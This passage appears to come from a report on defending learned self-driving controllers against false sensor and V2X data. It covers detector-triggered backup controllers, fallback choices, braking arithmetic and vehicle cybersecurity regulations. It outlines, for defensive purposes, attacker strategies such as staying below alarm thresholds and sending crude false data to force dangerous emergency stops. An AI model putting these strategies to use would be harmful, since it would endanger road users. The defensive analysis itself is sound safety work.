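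The design makes sense because the two controllers have different strengths. In the researchers' tests, conventional feedback controllers handled small disturbances well but large ones badly, while a learned controller that used camera images was less precise in normal driving but more resilient to strong attacks. Keeping the learned controller off until the detector raises an alarm preserves the feedback controller's precision in normal driving. The feedback controller also has a good chance of correcting any attack small enough to avoid the detector.

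However, the detector and the second controller have to react within the first second of an attack. The simulated car smooths its steering by keeping 90% of the previous command at each 0.1-second step. An attacker who constantly pushes to one side at full strength therefore controls 10% of the steering range after the first step and 65% after one second if nothing corrects it.

The attacker in the threat model trains against one of three ordinary drivers, so the 78% may not hold for an attacker trained against the corrected system. Such an attacker might learn to stay just below the alarm threshold during a lane change, when even a small deviation can cause a side collision.

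### Falling back

Once a car suspects false data, it can slow down, ignore the suspect source, or hand control to a simpler system.

Ignoring radio messages is a reasonable first step if the car's own sensors still agree with each other. But the car then needs a longer following gap, because it no longer gets early warning of braking ahead. Suppose it follows at 20 m/s with a gap of 12 metres and needs 30 metres without the radio. If it drives 2 m/s slower than the vehicle ahead, it takes nine seconds to open the gap, and until then it may be too close to stop safely if that vehicle brakes hard. A car that is likely to lose its radio link occasionally should probably never follow that closely.

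A simpler backup controller might keep the lane and maintain a safe stopping distance using its own radar. It needs separate sensors because, like a safety filter, it will make the same mistake if it reads the same corrupted gap data. It will also drive less well. Without V2X messages or a learned policy, the car may have to skip an unprotected left turn and take another route.

Slowing down may be what the attacker wants, even though it seems the safest choice. The "brake" attack by Pintor and colleagues made the car stop in its lane, where other vehicles could run into it. If every alarm triggers an emergency stop, an attacker can stop the car with crude false data that are certain to set off the detector, without having to fool the policy. This takes much less skill than creating an optimised error.

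Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 30 metres apart, and the front car brakes at 6 m/s² after a false alarm. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard, but still hits the front car about four seconds after the alarm, with a speed difference of 9 m/s (32 km/h). If the front car slows at 2 m/s² instead, the driver behind has plenty of room to stop.

The fallback should therefore brake gently at first, and brake hard only if an independent sensor confirms an obstacle. However, an attacker who can hide a real obstacle from that sensor will delay the hard braking. The right response also depends on where the car is. Before an intersection it can wait, but halfway across it should usually keep going, because stopping would leave it in the path of crossing traffic. A test of any fallback should count unnecessary stops and abandoned manoeuvres as well as crashes, and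 include an attacker who tries to cause them.

### What cybersecurity rules require

In countries that apply it, UN Regulation 155, in force since 2021, makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model. A manufacturer needs a certified management system for cyber risks. For each vehicle type, it must assess the risks, take measures against them and test whether those measures work. It must also monitor attacks on vehicles already on the road. The regulation's list of threats includes forged V2X and satellite messages.

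ISO/SAE 21434, an industry standard published in 2021, describes an engineering process for this work, from threat analysis during design to incident response and the end of the vehicle's life. It does not prescribe particular technologies.

Neither document sets a specific test for learned driving policies, or a perturbation bound or collision rate that a policy must meet. The regulation's general duty to test security measures could cover such a test if a manufacturer relied on the policy's robustness as one. A manufacturer can more easily rely on checking that messages are authentic, which the regulation lists as a countermeasure. This check would stop a forged message, but not a false speed report with a valid signature.
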